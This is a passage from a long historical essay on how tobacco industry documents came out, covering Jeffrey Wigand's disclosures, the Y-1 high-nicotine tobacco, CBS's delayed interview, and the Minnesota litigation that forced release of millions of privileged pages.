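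One of those few was Ellis's 1962 speech. The company said he had only borrowed the words of the Royal College of Physicians, a British medical body that had used a similar phrase three months earlier. The FDA read the whole speech and concluded that he was giving his own opinion. The company had a better argument about vocabulary, because even Glantz accepted that "addiction" carried less stigma in the 1960s, so the word alone may be weaker evidence than it seems. But Battelle's scientists also wrote about craving, and Green wrote about the loss of choice, and these descriptions would be damaging whatever the companies called the condition.

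The company's claim that British employees did not speak for Brown and Williamson is weak for 1963, because Ellis sent the Battelle reports to its president, William Cutchins, as well as to Yeaman. The claim is more reasonable for British papers that perhaps nobody in Louisville read. Some later papers did reach Brown and Williamson, including a report that a British-American Tobacco scientist sent to its chief operating officer in 1984, which gave nicotine as the reason "why people inhale smoke".

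The charge that the papers were selective is harder to settle from the papers alone, though the company was free to release the rest. A clearer limitation is that the leaked papers end in about 1985, so they provide little evidence of what Brown and Williamson's managers thought in 1994. The FDA partly filled that gap with memos from 1992, when British-American Tobacco was considering buying a maker of nicotine patches. Brown and Williamson's researchers doubted that a patch could match a cigarette, which delivers nicotine faster and lets smokers control the dose.

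The papers also concern only one manufacturer and its parent, so they cannot establish what other companies knew. The FDA needed other companies' documents for that. In 1972 Claude Teague, a research manager at R.J. Reynolds, described the tobacco industry as a specialised "segment of the pharmaceutical industry". Reynolds replied that Teague was only offering a hypothesis for discussion. But in the same memo Teague stated unconditionally that confirmed smokers were mainly seeking the effects of nicotine.

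## Jeffrey Wigand's disclosures

Jeffrey Wigand ran research and development at Brown and Williamson from January 1989 to March 1993. The leaked papers do not cover those years. He secretly helped the FDA in 1994, gave an interview to CBS's "60 Minutes" in August 1995, and testified for the state of Mississippi that November. Brown and Williamson sued him and hired investigators to look into his past.

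### Safer cigarettes and pipe tobacco

Wigand was a biochemist who had worked for about two decades at health-care companies such as Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson. Brown and Williamson hired him to develop a cigarette that would cause less disease. It paid him $300,000 a year and gave him a staff of 243. According to Brenner's mostly sympathetic *Vanity Fair* profile, *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), the company wanted a rival to a new low-tar cigarette from R.J. Reynolds. Three months after Brown and Williamson hired Wigand, Reynolds withdrew its cigarette because it tasted unpleasant, and his project lost much of its commercial purpose.

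In *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (2007), Wigand recalled that the executives who interviewed him for the job said openly that nicotine was highly addictive. The company then sent him for three days of orientation at Shook, Hardy and Bacon, a Kansas City law firm that defended the industry. Lawyers there told him that nicotine was not addictive and that the Surgeon General's science was flawed.

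In September 1989 the research heads of British-American Tobacco's companies met in Vancouver to discuss safer cigarettes, passive smoking and cigarettes less likely to start fires. Wigand says Kendrick Wells, the lawyer who had written the "deadwood" memo in 1985, then cut the minutes to about three pages and took out the discussion of safer cigarettes. A smoker's lawyer could have used that discussion as an admission that ordinary cigarettes were unsafe.

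The details are uncertain. Wigand has said at different times that the original minutes ran to 12 pages and to about 18. Wells testified that the chief executive, Raymond Pritchard, had assigned Wigand himself to revise them. But by both men's accounts, the company wanted a record of the meeting that differed from the one its scientists had first received.

According to Wigand, British-American Tobacco announced at a January 1990 meeting in New York that lawyers would review all scientific reports before they became permanent records. It also moved the work on safer cigarettes to its laboratory in Southampton, England. Wigand complained to Thomas Sandefur, then president of Brown and Williamson. He says Sandefur told him that pursuing a safer cigarette would expose the company to lawsuits over everything else it sold. Brown and Williamson called this and his other accounts of talks with Sandefur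 completely false.

Wigand stayed for three more years. He had a mortgage and two young daughters, one of whom had spina bifida and depended on his medical insurance. He began studying additives. His worst quarrel with Sandefur was over coumarin, a sweet flavouring that had caused tumours in laboratory animals. The industry had removed it from cigarettes by 1988, but Brown and Williamson still used it in Sir Walter Raleigh pipe tobacco. Wigand blamed a gap in the law, which required companies to give the government a list of additives in cigarettes but not in pipe tobacco.

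In August 1992 Wigand received a draft report from a government testing programme with stronger evidence that coumarin caused cancer in animals. He wanted the company to remove coumarin at once. By his account, Sandefur told him to keep looking for a substitute, because removing coumarin before he found one would hurt sales. Wigand wrote a memo setting out the evidence and asked the company's toxicologist to write another in support, but the toxicologist refused.

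Sandefur became chief executive in January 1993, and the company fired Wigand on 24 March. Wigand says coumarin was the reason, while the company told him that he communicated badly and performed poorly. His appraisals had been good for three years before they became negative, which fits his account that he asked too many questions. But another executive had put him on notice in the summer of 1992, probably before he wrote the memo. He was also plainly difficult to work with. A mentor at an earlier company used to pull on his own ear in meetings to signal Wigand to quiet down.

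### The second confidentiality agreement

Wigand left with two years of salary and health insurance. In September 1993 Brown and Williamson cut off both and sued him, alleging that he had broken the secrecy clause in his contract by discussing his pay with another employee. The company offered to drop the suit and restore the benefits if he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. Under it, he could not discuss the company's internal workings unless a company lawyer was present or had approved his words beforehand.

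Wigand signed because his daughter needed the insurance. The company got a stronger contract, but it also gave Wigand a grievance, and he knew a great deal about its research. He told Brenner that if the company had "just left me alone, I probably would have gone away".

### "Research" and the Portuguese patent

When congressional staff asked Wigand for help early in 1994, he told the company, as the agreement required. In April an anonymous caller twice threatened his daughters. He did not know who was behind the calls, but he went to the FBI, began to carry a gun and stopped reporting to the company. That month he watched the executives' hearing on television and heard Sandefur say he believed nicotine was not addictive.

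In May Wigand began secretly advising the FDA. He travelled to its offices in Maryland under assumed names, used unmarked entrances and had the code name "Research". He taught the agency's staff about cigarette design and tobacco chemistry and guided them through documents they already had. He may also have helped them request specific papers from Brown and Williamson, which was useful because tobacco companies often answered broad requests with truckloads of paper.

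Wigand's most useful tip concerned Y-1, a tobacco plant with about twice the usual nicotine. According to Bergman and Zill, he told the FDA that Brown and Williamson had hired a biotechnology company, DNA Plant Technology, to develop the plant. He also told the agency to look in Brazil for a patent written in Portuguese. Lowell Bergman was the CBS producer who had persuaded Wigand to talk, so he was not a neutral source on Wigand's importance, but other evidence supports the account of Y-1.

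Ten FDA staff visited Brown and Williamson in Louisville and asked about genetic work on nicotine without revealing what they had heard. Company officials denied breeding tobacco for high or low nicotine. The FDA then found the patent, which described a leaf containing about 6 percent nicotine. The patent showed only that someone had developed the plant, so investigators also searched customs records and found an invoice for more than half a million pounds of Y-1, shipped from Brazil to Brown and Williamson in September 1992. Faced with this evidence, the company admitted that it had millions of pounds of the tobacco in American warehouses and had used it in five brands. The agency could now prove its case without mentioning Wigand.

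David Kessler, the head of the FDA, presented these findings to Henry Waxman's subcommittee on 21 June 1994. Sandefur testified two days later. Thomas Bliley, the Virginia Republican who had defended the executives in April, asked him whether the company manipulated nicotine levels. Sandefur replied, "We do not manipulate the nicotine levels of our cigarettes."

The two men disagreed partly about what counted as controlling nicotine. Kessler had shown that Brown and Williamson had gone to great trouble to obtain Y-1, a leaf with more nicotine. The company said it was only trying to make cigarettes safer. Removing tar usually removes nicotine too, and a stronger leaf can make up the loss, so a cigarette containing Y-1 need not deliver more nicotine than an ordinary one. But a company that breeds a plant to keep nicotine up while tar goes down is deliberately controlling the nicotine level.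 That was the important point for the FDA, which was looking for evidence of intent.

### What later documents added about Y-1

In 1998 the Associated Press searched millions of pages that British-American Tobacco had handed over in a Minnesota lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Papers Detail Big Tobacco’s Search for Stronger Nicotine* reports the results. The stronger-nicotine project began in 1977, when Brown and Williamson paid a North Carolina farmer, Lloyd Vernon Jones, to grow five experimental tobacco varieties on his 18-acre farm. Two survived, and in 1983 the company took them away and passed them to DNA Plant Technology, which improved their yield and resistance to disease.

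The Y-1 project was much bigger than Kessler had known. Executives at the parent company's headquarters in London coordinated it, and researchers sent seed and pollen to affiliates in at least nine countries. In 1990 a Brown and Williamson researcher warned that Y-1 might be too strong for people who smoked light cigarettes. Scientists in Southampton solved the problem by expanding the tobacco with carbon dioxide, which released its nicotine more gradually.

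These papers also make the reason for the project clearer. A 1979 Brown and Williamson research report proposed using high-nicotine leaf in a very low-tar cigarette, which would give smokers more "impact" than they would expect from the nicotine level the government measured. On 8 March 1994, five weeks before the executives' hearing, a British-American Tobacco scientist hoped that a study of Y-1 would help the company "manipulate and modify" nicotine's effect on smokers. Sandefur may never have seen that report. Sharon Boyse, a Brown and Williamson spokeswoman, said that much of the research was experimental and that the cigarettes in the March study, which would have "tasted like a cigar", were nothing like those on sale. That is a reasonable objection to relying on one study, but Y-1 itself had been sold in ordinary cigarettes.

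Using Y-1 was legal, but exporting the seed required a special permit, and the Department of Agriculture said Brown and Williamson had never applied for one. Between 1985 and 1991 the company grew more than 140,000 pounds of Y-1 in the United States, despite an agreement with the government not to grow high-nicotine tobacco there. After Kessler's testimony, the company promised to stop using Y-1, mainly because of the bad publicity. It started using high-nicotine tobacco again in 1995, and by 1998 Y-1 was in nine American brands.

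### Why CBS held back the interview

Bergman met Wigand because he needed a chemist to interpret a crate of Philip Morris papers about fire-safe cigarettes, which someone had left on his doorstep in California in 1993. A fire-safety campaigner gave him Wigand's name. For weeks Wigand would not come to the phone. In February 1994 Bergman rang at midnight and said he would be in a Louisville hotel lobby at 11 the next morning. Wigand came and refused to discuss Brown and Williamson, but he agreed to interpret the Philip Morris papers, and CBS paid him $12,000. "60 Minutes" broadcast its story on the papers in March 1994.

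Bergman needed almost another year and a half to get Wigand on camera. By then Wigand was also advising ABC on its defence against Philip Morris's libel suit, and his name had appeared on ABC's witness list. Bergman feared that Brown and Williamson would ask a court to silence Wigand and wanted the interview on tape first. They recorded it in August 1995. CBS promised in writing not to broadcast it without Wigand's permission and agreed to protect him financially if the company sued him for libel.

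On 12 September Ellen Kaden, CBS's general counsel, told the programme's senior staff that the network might be liable for tortious interference, which means inducing someone to break a contract with somebody else. Brown and Williamson could sue CBS, claiming that it had induced Wigand to break his confidentiality agreement with the company. Unlike in a libel suit, CBS could not defend itself by showing that the story was true.

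Such claims could be very expensive. Texaco had gone into temporary bankruptcy after Pennzoil sued it for interfering with its deal to buy an oil company. Laurence Tisch, who now controlled CBS, had testified in that case, though he denied that the case affected the decision about Wigand.

In *Fighting Back*, Shepard (1996) asked media lawyers whether CBS was prudent or timid. Henry Kaufman, of a group that helps news organisations fight libel suits, said nobody had won such a claim over a published story. Other lawyers thought CBS was vulnerable only if it had given Wigand something valuable for talking. The *Wall Street Journal* then revealed the $12,000 fee and the promise of financial protection, and one of the lawyers said he was not surprised that CBS had withdrawn the interview.

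The promise was more of a problem for CBS than the fee, which it had paid more than a year earlier for work on another company's papers. But CBS might well have won the lawsuit it was trying to avoid. Thousands of pages of Brown and Williamson's own documents were already on the internet, so the company would have had trouble showing how much the interview had damaged it.

CBS's owners and executives had other reasons to avoid a legal fight. The network was about to merge with Westinghouse, which gave it an unusually strong reason to avoid a huge lawsuit, and a filing with financial regulators showed that Kaden stood to gain nearly $1.2 million from the deal. Tisch's family company owned Lorillard, which was buying six cigarette brands from Brown and Williamson. His son Andrew was one of the executives whose 1994 testimony prosecutors were examining, and the programme included film of it.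 A CBS spokesman said the merger had not influenced the decision, and Tisch said he knew nothing about the purchase of the brands. These financial interests do not prove that Kaden's legal advice was insincere.

In early November, Kaden gave the order to drop the story. Bergman had not finished checking it and had planned to spend at least another month looking for witnesses and documents. On 12 November "60 Minutes" showed a version without Wigand, and its correspondent Mike Wallace told viewers that CBS management had forbidden the interview. Five days later the New York *Daily News*, which had obtained a draft transcript, published Wigand's name and main allegations. CBS then promised to cover all his legal costs. Brown and Williamson sued him on 21 November for theft, fraud and breach of contract.

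On 26 January 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* published extracts from Wigand's sealed Mississippi testimony, which repeated much of what he had told Wallace. Westinghouse now owned CBS, and the new president of CBS News called the story a priority. On 4 February "60 Minutes" broadcast the interview, which CBS had previously been afraid to air. Wallace told viewers that a lawsuit was still possible.

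### Conflicting orders in Kentucky and Mississippi

Wigand testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. Richard Scruggs, the state's lead lawyer, also represented Wigand without charge and had a strong interest in getting him to testify.

Mississippi had subpoenaed Wigand, and the courts there rejected Brown and Williamson's attempt to stop him from testifying. But the company had obtained an order in Kentucky that barred him from revealing what it called trade secrets. The order was more dangerous to him than the confidentiality agreement because he lived in Kentucky, and its courts could jail him for contempt.

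Wigand went to the courthouse in Pascagoula to testify in late November 1995, but arrived very late because he could not decide whether to go through with it. One of his lawyers, Ephraim Margolin, had reminded him that he might go to jail. About 15 tobacco lawyers were waiting for him at the courthouse. He testified for four hours. A Justice Department prosecutor attended, and the court sealed the transcript.

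Brown and Williamson asked for a contempt ruling, but Wigand never went to jail. In early December the Kentucky Supreme Court suspended the order and agreed to hear his appeal, according to *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995). Later that month a federal judge in Washington barred the company from questioning Wigand for six months, to give criminal investigators time to interview him.

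### Which allegations held up

Wigand's most serious charge was that Sandefur had lied to Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* reported his testimony that Sandefur and other officers had often said they were in "the nicotine delivery business". But the remark is weak evidence of perjury, because someone could think that smokers want nicotine without believing they are addicted to it. No one else publicly confirmed Wigand's account of Sandefur's views. Sandefur died in 1996, while prosecutors were still investigating.

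Much stronger evidence supports what Wigand said about the products. He testified that the company used ammonia to increase nicotine's effect, and explained in 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996) that ammonia allows the lungs to absorb nicotine more quickly. A Brown and Williamson handbook for tobacco blenders described the method. British-American Tobacco's scientists had also reported in 1966 that smokers responded more strongly when nicotine reached the brain faster. The company said it added ammonia for flavour, which may have been one reason, but its researchers knew that ammonia also increased nicotine's effect.

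Documents also confirmed that the company had used coumarin in pipe tobacco until at least 1992. Gordon Smith, a lawyer for Brown and Williamson, admitted that it had used the additive but insisted that its use was "entirely safe for humans". The government's study was on rats and mice, so it could not prove how dangerous coumarin was to pipe smokers. Wigand is the only source for the claim that Sandefur kept coumarin in the tobacco to protect sales.

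The Y-1 allegation was the best supported, because the FDA had confirmed most of it before Wigand testified. He added that the company had exported the seed illegally. DNA Plant Technology's guilty plea and the Department of Agriculture's statement about permits support that claim.

Wigand also testified that lawyers had edited research records and that the company had sent documents abroad to keep them out of American courts. Wells's own memos from the 1980s make both claims plausible. But the documents that Merrell Williams copied provide less independent support than they appear to, because Stanton Glantz showed them to Wigand in June 1995, before Wigand recorded his interview or testified. They may have shaped how he remembered and described his years at the company. This problem does not affect his tips about Y-1, because he gave them to the FDA a year earlier and investigators checked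 them against a patent and customs records.

### The 500-page dossier

Late in 1995 Brown and Williamson's lawyers hired Terry Lenzner, a former Watergate investigator, to look into Wigand's past. They also hired John Scanlon, a well-connected New York publicist, to take the results to reporters. Lenzner's firm produced a 500-page file called *The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record*. It accused Wigand of shoplifting, domestic violence, false insurance claims and lying about his career. It also recorded that he had returned a damaged knife to a manufacturer and had made an allegedly false claim for $95.20 of dry cleaning.

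A Louisville television station broadcast some of the accusations. Scanlon repeated them for weeks to Don Hewitt, the executive producer of "60 Minutes", who sometimes shared a helicopter with him to their country houses. Hewitt was at first inclined to believe him, but later saw the campaign as an attempt to ruin a witness and decided that the programme should include it.

The company made a worse mistake when it gave the *Wall Street Journal* the whole file, which nobody at Brown and Williamson had checked, according to Brenner. *Journal* reporters checked the main charges, while Jack Palladino, an investigator hired by Scruggs, gathered evidence for Wigand's side. On 1 February 1996 the newspaper reported that "scanty or contradictory evidence" supported many of the serious allegations. It found that some were plainly false, including the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting.

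Some of the charges were based on real incidents. Wigand admitted walking out of a shop with a $10 bottle of liquor in his pocket. He said he had gone to get cash from his car, and the authorities dropped the case. His wife, Lucretia, said he had hit her in the face during a drunken quarrel, while he said she had hit him first, with a coat hanger. She cited abuse when she filed for divorce in early 1996. None of this showed whether he was telling the truth about cigarettes, but reporters could hardly ignore it once the company had made his honesty the issue.

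The dossier was more credible when it quoted Wigand's earlier testimony. After he signed the second agreement, the Justice Department questioned him about fire-safe cigarettes with a company lawyer present. He testified that nobody could make such a cigarette and that, as far as he knew, Brown and Williamson had never committed fraud. He later explained that he had not yet analysed the Philip Morris papers, which persuaded him that a fire-safe cigarette was feasible. This may explain his first answer but not his second, because he already knew about the Vancouver minutes and the coumarin memo. He also claimed that he had followed the company's legal advice to keep to its official position. If so, the company was attacking his credibility over an answer it had encouraged him to give.

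Smith maintained that the file contained no material errors. He also complained, fairly, that the newspapers printed Wigand's testimony before the company's lawyers had cross-examined him. Scanlon argued that any company would try to discredit a witness it considered dishonest. But he was spreading the charges privately among journalists, not making them in court, where Wigand could have answered them and a judge could have excluded irrelevant ones. The Justice Department opened an investigation into whether Scanlon and the company had tried to intimidate a witness.

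The company's file also omitted its own favourable appraisals of Wigand. After firing him, the company had given him a letter that praised his "high level of technical knowledge and expertise". When Wallace read this out, Smith replied that the letter resulted from a negotiation with Wigand's lawyer.

### The end of the lawsuit and what it cost Wigand

In January 1995, months before the interview, Wigand began teaching science and Japanese at a Louisville high school for about $30,000 a year, a tenth of his old salary. He seemed to enjoy the job, but because of the publicity, the school had to post a sheriff's deputy at his classroom door. Guards opened the family's mail and escorted his daughters to school.

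In January 1996 someone put a bullet and another threat in the family's mailbox. Wigand's wife, Lucretia, asked him to leave the house, and he spent about two weeks in a hotel under a false name, across the street from Brown and Williamson's headquarters. After he argued with an FBI agent who was investigating the threat, the agent obtained a warrant, seized his computer and told lawyers that Wigand was a suspect. The journalist Marie Brenner found no evidence that he had sent the threat.

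Brown and Williamson's lawyers questioned Wigand for 11 days in the Kentucky case. The suit ended on 20 June 1997, the day state attorneys general and the industry agreed on a national settlement. Wigand says the attorneys general refused to sign unless the company dropped its claims against him. Their bargaining power freed him to speak, since no court had decided whether the confidentiality agreement could lawfully keep him quiet.

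Wigand said that he struggled to find work for the first time in his career, and that years later, when he campaigned for a smoking ban in Charleston, South Carolina, someone wrote threats on his car and front door. In 2007 he told Congress that no whistleblower law had protected him, and that he would probably have come forward after his first year at Brown and Williamson if he had known his family would be safe.

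## From leaked papers to court-ordered disclosure

Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, released its employees from their confidentiality agreements three months before the national settlement that ended Brown and Williamson's suit against Wigand. This allowed them to testify against the industry, and Liggett also handed over documents. Minnesota's lawyers then made the industry produce about 35 million pages, nearly 9,000 times as many as Merrell Williams had copied.

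### Why Liggett broke ranks

Bennett LeBow, a financier who bought troubled companies, controlled Liggett through a holding company, Brooke Group. In March 1996 he settled a class action by smokers and, two days later, lawsuits by five states. On 20 March 1997 he settled with 22 states. Under the *Attorneys General Settlement Agreement* (1997), Liggett had to print a warning on its packs that smoking is addictive and, for 25 years, pay a quarter of its pre-tax profits into a fund. It also had to acknowledge publicly that smoking causes lung cancer and that nicotine is addictive. The New York Times' *Cigarette Maker Admits That Smoking Can Cause Cancer* (1997) noted that the admission reversed earlier sworn testimony.

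Liggett's admission was weaker evidence than it sounded, because it cited the Surgeon General and outside researchers and revealed nothing about its own scientists' findings. The company still denied wrongdoing, and the agreement barred anyone from using it as proof of liability. The states mainly wanted files and witnesses. They expected no money from the unprofitable company, according to Business Insurance's *Tobacco company breaks ranks* (1997). The Irish Times' *Tobacco group breaks ranks* reported that Arizona's attorney general, Grant Woods, said Liggett was "turning state's evidence".

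The industry's refusal to settle protected large profits at Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, but Liggett had about 2 percent of the market, barely broke even and was deep in debt. According to PBS, LeBow thought that losing to even one of the first five states would bankrupt Liggett. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) points out that he also had little to lose personally. He owned more than half of Brooke Group and would take most of any gain, while its lenders would bear much of the loss if his plan failed.

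The 1996 settlements were also part of a takeover battle. LeBow was trying to gain control of RJR Nabisco, and his terms would have covered it too if it had merged with Liggett. RJR Nabisco's shareholders rejected him that April, but settling separately was still profitable. In the two days after the 1996 announcements, Brooke Group gained $30 million in market value, while the other tobacco companies lost more than $7 billion. Under the 1997 agreement, if the whole industry settled, Liggett would pay at most a third as much per pack as any other company. In November 1998 Philip Morris paid $300 million for three small Liggett brands with annual sales of $60 million. Dahiya and Yermack regard this as the price of persuading LeBow to give up his favourable terms.

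Liggett could waive only its own privilege. Tobacco lawyers had long shared papers as part of a joint defence, and the other companies claimed privilege over these shared papers too. Liggett gave the disputed papers to judges under seal. In Minnesota, about 2,000 of Liggett's documents became the first test of the industry's privilege claims.

### Requests and indexes in Minnesota

The state of Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the industry in August 1994, three months after the first news reports on Williams's papers. Many observers thought the leak and the Cipollone case had left little to discover. The companies offered to hand over only what they had produced in earlier lawsuits, but Minnesota refused.

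*Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) describes the disclosures that followed in Minnesota's lawsuit. All three writers were lawyers for the state, so the account is partisan, but it quotes the court's orders and cites the documents by number. Before 1994 Brown and Williamson had produced only 1,350 pages in all its lawsuits, about a third of what Williams copied. It eventually gave Minnesota more than four million. Philip Morris's production rose from about 140,000 pages to more than six million, and British-American Tobacco's from none to several million.

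Minnesota's requests covered nicotine, addiction, safer cigarettes, advertising and the destruction of records, among other subjects. Company lawyers objected that they did not know what "addictive" or "smoking and health" meant.

The state also wanted the indexes that the companies' lawyers had been compiling since the 1980s. The companies first said they had no indexes of the kind Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick had ordered them to produce, then said the indexes were protected legal work. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its own indexes. Fitzpatrick read samples, separated the lawyers' opinions from facts such as a document's date, author, recipients and title, and ordered the companies to hand over only the facts. Without them, he calculated, five lawyers working 12 hours a day would need nine years to read nine million pages at a minute each. The companies fought the order as far as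 the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear them, and the dispute took 16 months. Once the state's lawyers had the indexes, they could see which documents existed and which ones the companies were withholding.

Some of the most sensitive papers were abroad. Philip Morris did important smoking research at a laboratory in Cologne, Germany, and argued that it did not have to produce certain papers held by foreign affiliates. Minnesota had a handwritten note from the files of Thomas Osdene, the research director who had told DeNoble to withdraw his paper. The note began "Ship all documents to Cologne" and asked for important letters to go to Osdene's home, where he would "act on them and destroy". When lawyers asked him about it in a deposition, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Fitzpatrick called Philip Morris's failure to search its affiliates' files "an egregious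 attempt to hide information". American Tobacco never fully obeyed Fitzpatrick's orders, and he told the jury it could assume that the missing research was unfavourable.

### 230,000 claims of privilege

The companies claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents and often listed them in ways that concealed what they were. Reynolds described a 1955 report by its chemist Alan Rodgman, titled "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", as confidential information to help its lawyers give advice.

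On 9 May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that Minnesota had enough evidence to invoke the crime-fraud exception, under which a client who uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud loses the privilege. He cited evidence that the companies had denied known risks and had used lawyers to keep damaging research secret. He cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. The companies could still rebut the evidence before a special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to examine the claims.

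Fitzpatrick estimated that reading about 150,000 documents at five minutes each would take the special master, Mark Gehan, more than six years. Fitzpatrick therefore told both sides to sort the documents into categories, so that Gehan could read samples and make a recommendation for each category. The companies wanted a ruling on every document and refused to propose any categories, so Fitzpatrick used Minnesota's.

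Gehan began with the Liggett documents in July 1997. The companies could call any number of witnesses but called only one, who discussed two documents. Gehan asked whether fraud was more likely than not, a stricter test than most courts apply at this stage, but he defined fraud broadly enough to include failing to research a product's safety or to warn customers. He recommended releasing 834 of the Liggett documents, and Fitzpatrick agreed in December.

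Gehan chose documents at random from the other companies' much larger collection and told the companies which ones he would read. Their lawyers promptly withdrew many of their claims over those documents. He kept the documents in the sample anyway, because removing them could have undermined the procedure. In February 1998 he recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, mostly on scientific research and the industry's public statements. *Court official recommends chunk of tobacco documents stay sealed* (McCallum, 1998) reports that he would have let the companies keep more than 200,000 secret.

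Bob Weber, a lawyer for Reynolds, told the Minnesota Daily that a court should not take away privilege from documents nobody had read. His objection was serious, because a category labelled "scientific research" could easily include a genuine request for legal advice. The companies had made individual review impractical by claiming privilege so often, but that did not make every claim false. Minnesota's higher courts let the order stand. The appeals court said the companies had challenged the procedure too late, and the state supreme court said reading every document was impossible but did not decide whether the procedure was proper. On 6 April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the companies handed over the papers.

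The tobacco companies also had to give copies to Thomas Bliley, who had subpoenaed the documents for the House Commerce Committee. Most of the documents soon appeared on the committee's website.

### What discovery added

Minnesota obtained evidence about the rest of the industry that the Brown and Williamson papers could not supply. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British-American Tobacco, visited American companies and reported that everyone they met, with one exception, believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1967 Reynolds opened an animal laboratory that its staff called the "mouse house". Three years later it closed the laboratory and dismissed 26 scientists. Reynolds cited business reasons, but a British-American Tobacco memo linked the closure to a complaint from Philip Morris's president and a "tacit agreement" among American companies not to do such research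 themselves. Gehan found that the companies had not rebutted the evidence of an agreement.

The documents also supported Wigand's testimony about ammonia. Philip Morris began using it in about 1965, and in 1973 Reynolds studied Marlboro to find out why it was selling so well. Reynolds researchers concluded that Marlboro's smoke was less acidic, which left more nicotine in a form that smokers absorb quickly. In 1989 Brown and Williamson reported that every American manufacturer except Liggett used ammonia in at least some products.

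One of the 39,000 documents concerned DeNoble. In it, Shook, Hardy and Bacon, the law firm that had given Wigand his orientation, said it had found no paper explaining why Philip Morris closed DeNoble's laboratory. The firm thought one could easily conclude that an unfavourable legal analysis was the cause. But it had sent that analysis in July 1984, three months after DeNoble's manager told him to switch off the equipment, so the analysis cannot have caused the closure. The document does support DeNoble's account that lawyers considered his work dangerous.

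The companies settled on 8 May 1998, just before the case went to the jury. They agreed to keep the documents open to the public in two depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England, which held British-American Tobacco's papers. Later that year the national settlement with the states extended public access to documents from future American lawsuits until 2010, according to the World Health Organization's *The Tobacco Industry Documents* (2002). American companies also put their papers online, partly to head off stricter demands from Congress, according to NSRA's *Background on the Philip Morris paper trail*. Most of the Guildford papers were still available only on site in 2002. *Open doorway to truth* reports that the total later reached about 70 million pages.

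### How much the leak mattered

Ciresi and colleagues count Williams's papers, Waxman's hearings and David Kessler's disclosures among the revelations that set off the lawsuits of 1994. *The move to open*, a medical librarian's account, reports that lawyers for the states also used the university library's copies of the papers. The papers described nicotine research in Europe and a plan to move sensitive files to England, and these details probably helped plaintiffs decide what to ask for. But an experienced tobacco lawyer might have asked about these subjects anyway.

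Minnesota relied heavily on memos that the companies had produced in ordinary discovery, and used them to gain access to privileged ones, so it did not need the leak for most of its evidence of fraud. Cipollone's lawyers had also obtained thousands of pages of documents in the 1980s without an informant, though they could not afford to continue the case.

Documents from discovery were easier to use in court than leaked ones. The companies had produced them under a judge's orders, so they could hardly call them stolen or question where they came from. No jury saw the leaked papers until August 1996, when a Florida jury awarded a smoker $750,000.

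Documents produced in discovery could still be kept from the public. ABC, for example, had to return the papers it had obtained from Philip Morris. Minnesota avoided this by making public access part of its settlement.

Williams had been copying papers since 1988, but once he found lawyers willing to help, newspapers had the story within weeks. From that point, the leak was faster than Minnesota's case, which took three years and eight months to get from the complaint to the privileged documents. The case spread the work and the risk among a state government, an insurer and a large law firm, and no single employee had to face a lawsuit or jail to obtain the papers.

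The argument about selection continued even after the disclosure of 35 million pages. The state used only about 2,000 documents at trial, and the companies accused its lawyers of "cherry-picking", much as Brown and Williamson had accused Williams. Gehan noted that the companies neither disputed the contents of the documents nor produced others from their own files to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

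### The racketeering judgment

In 1999 the US government brought a civil case against the tobacco industry under federal racketeering law, which applies to people who run an enterprise through a pattern of certain offences, including fraud. The case depended on showing that the companies had acted together, and the government alleged that they had been conspiring to deceive smokers since 1953. One company's leaked files could hardly have proved that, but the documents from discovery let the government compare what several companies wrote privately with what they all told the public.

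In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired to mislead the public about the dangers of smoking. She found that they had deceived people about how addictive nicotine was and how they designed cigarettes to deliver more of it. She ordered them to publish corrections on both points, among others. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. Her 1,600-page decision also required the companies to keep sending documents to Minnesota, MPR News reported in *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006).

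### Destroyed and withheld files

Courts can release only documents that still exist. At a meeting in May 1986, British-American Tobacco's lawyers discussed its chairman's worry that the company might seem to have begun destroying documents only when lawsuits became likely. They decided to have no destruction policy and to have researchers hold a "spring clean" of loose papers instead, which could include destroying earlier drafts.

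The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Letter of Request for International Judicial Assistance* quotes the minutes and asks British judges to question Andrew Foyle, a London solicitor who had advised the company. It presents the government's account of a destruction scheme as allegations, not findings. It also acknowledges notes of a 1992 call in which Foyle warned that solicitors had to make sure clients preserved documents. In March 2002 an Australian judge threw out the defence of the company's Australian subsidiary for destroying relevant papers, but an appeals court reversed the decision that December.

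The evidence against Reynolds was also incomplete. In one Reynolds memo, the writer offered to remove research reports from the files if this became necessary to defend lawsuits, and suggested "misinterpretation of data" as a reason. On the day Minnesota's lawyers showed the memo to the jury, they presented no evidence that anyone had removed the reports, according to the Minnesota Daily. The companies had most reason to destroy the most damaging papers, so any destruction would make the surviving record look better for them. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* therefore treats its findings as conservative.

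Companies may still withhold papers as privileged or as trade secrets, but they must list them. The UCSF Industry Documents Library marks these entries with a lock and advises readers to look for an unrestricted copy elsewhere in the archive, though sometimes there is none. Researchers studying how the industry tried to influence a scientific report for the FDA found that Philip Morris, Reynolds, and Brown and Williamson were still withholding drafts of their presentations to the panel's working group.

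## How far the disclosures changed politics

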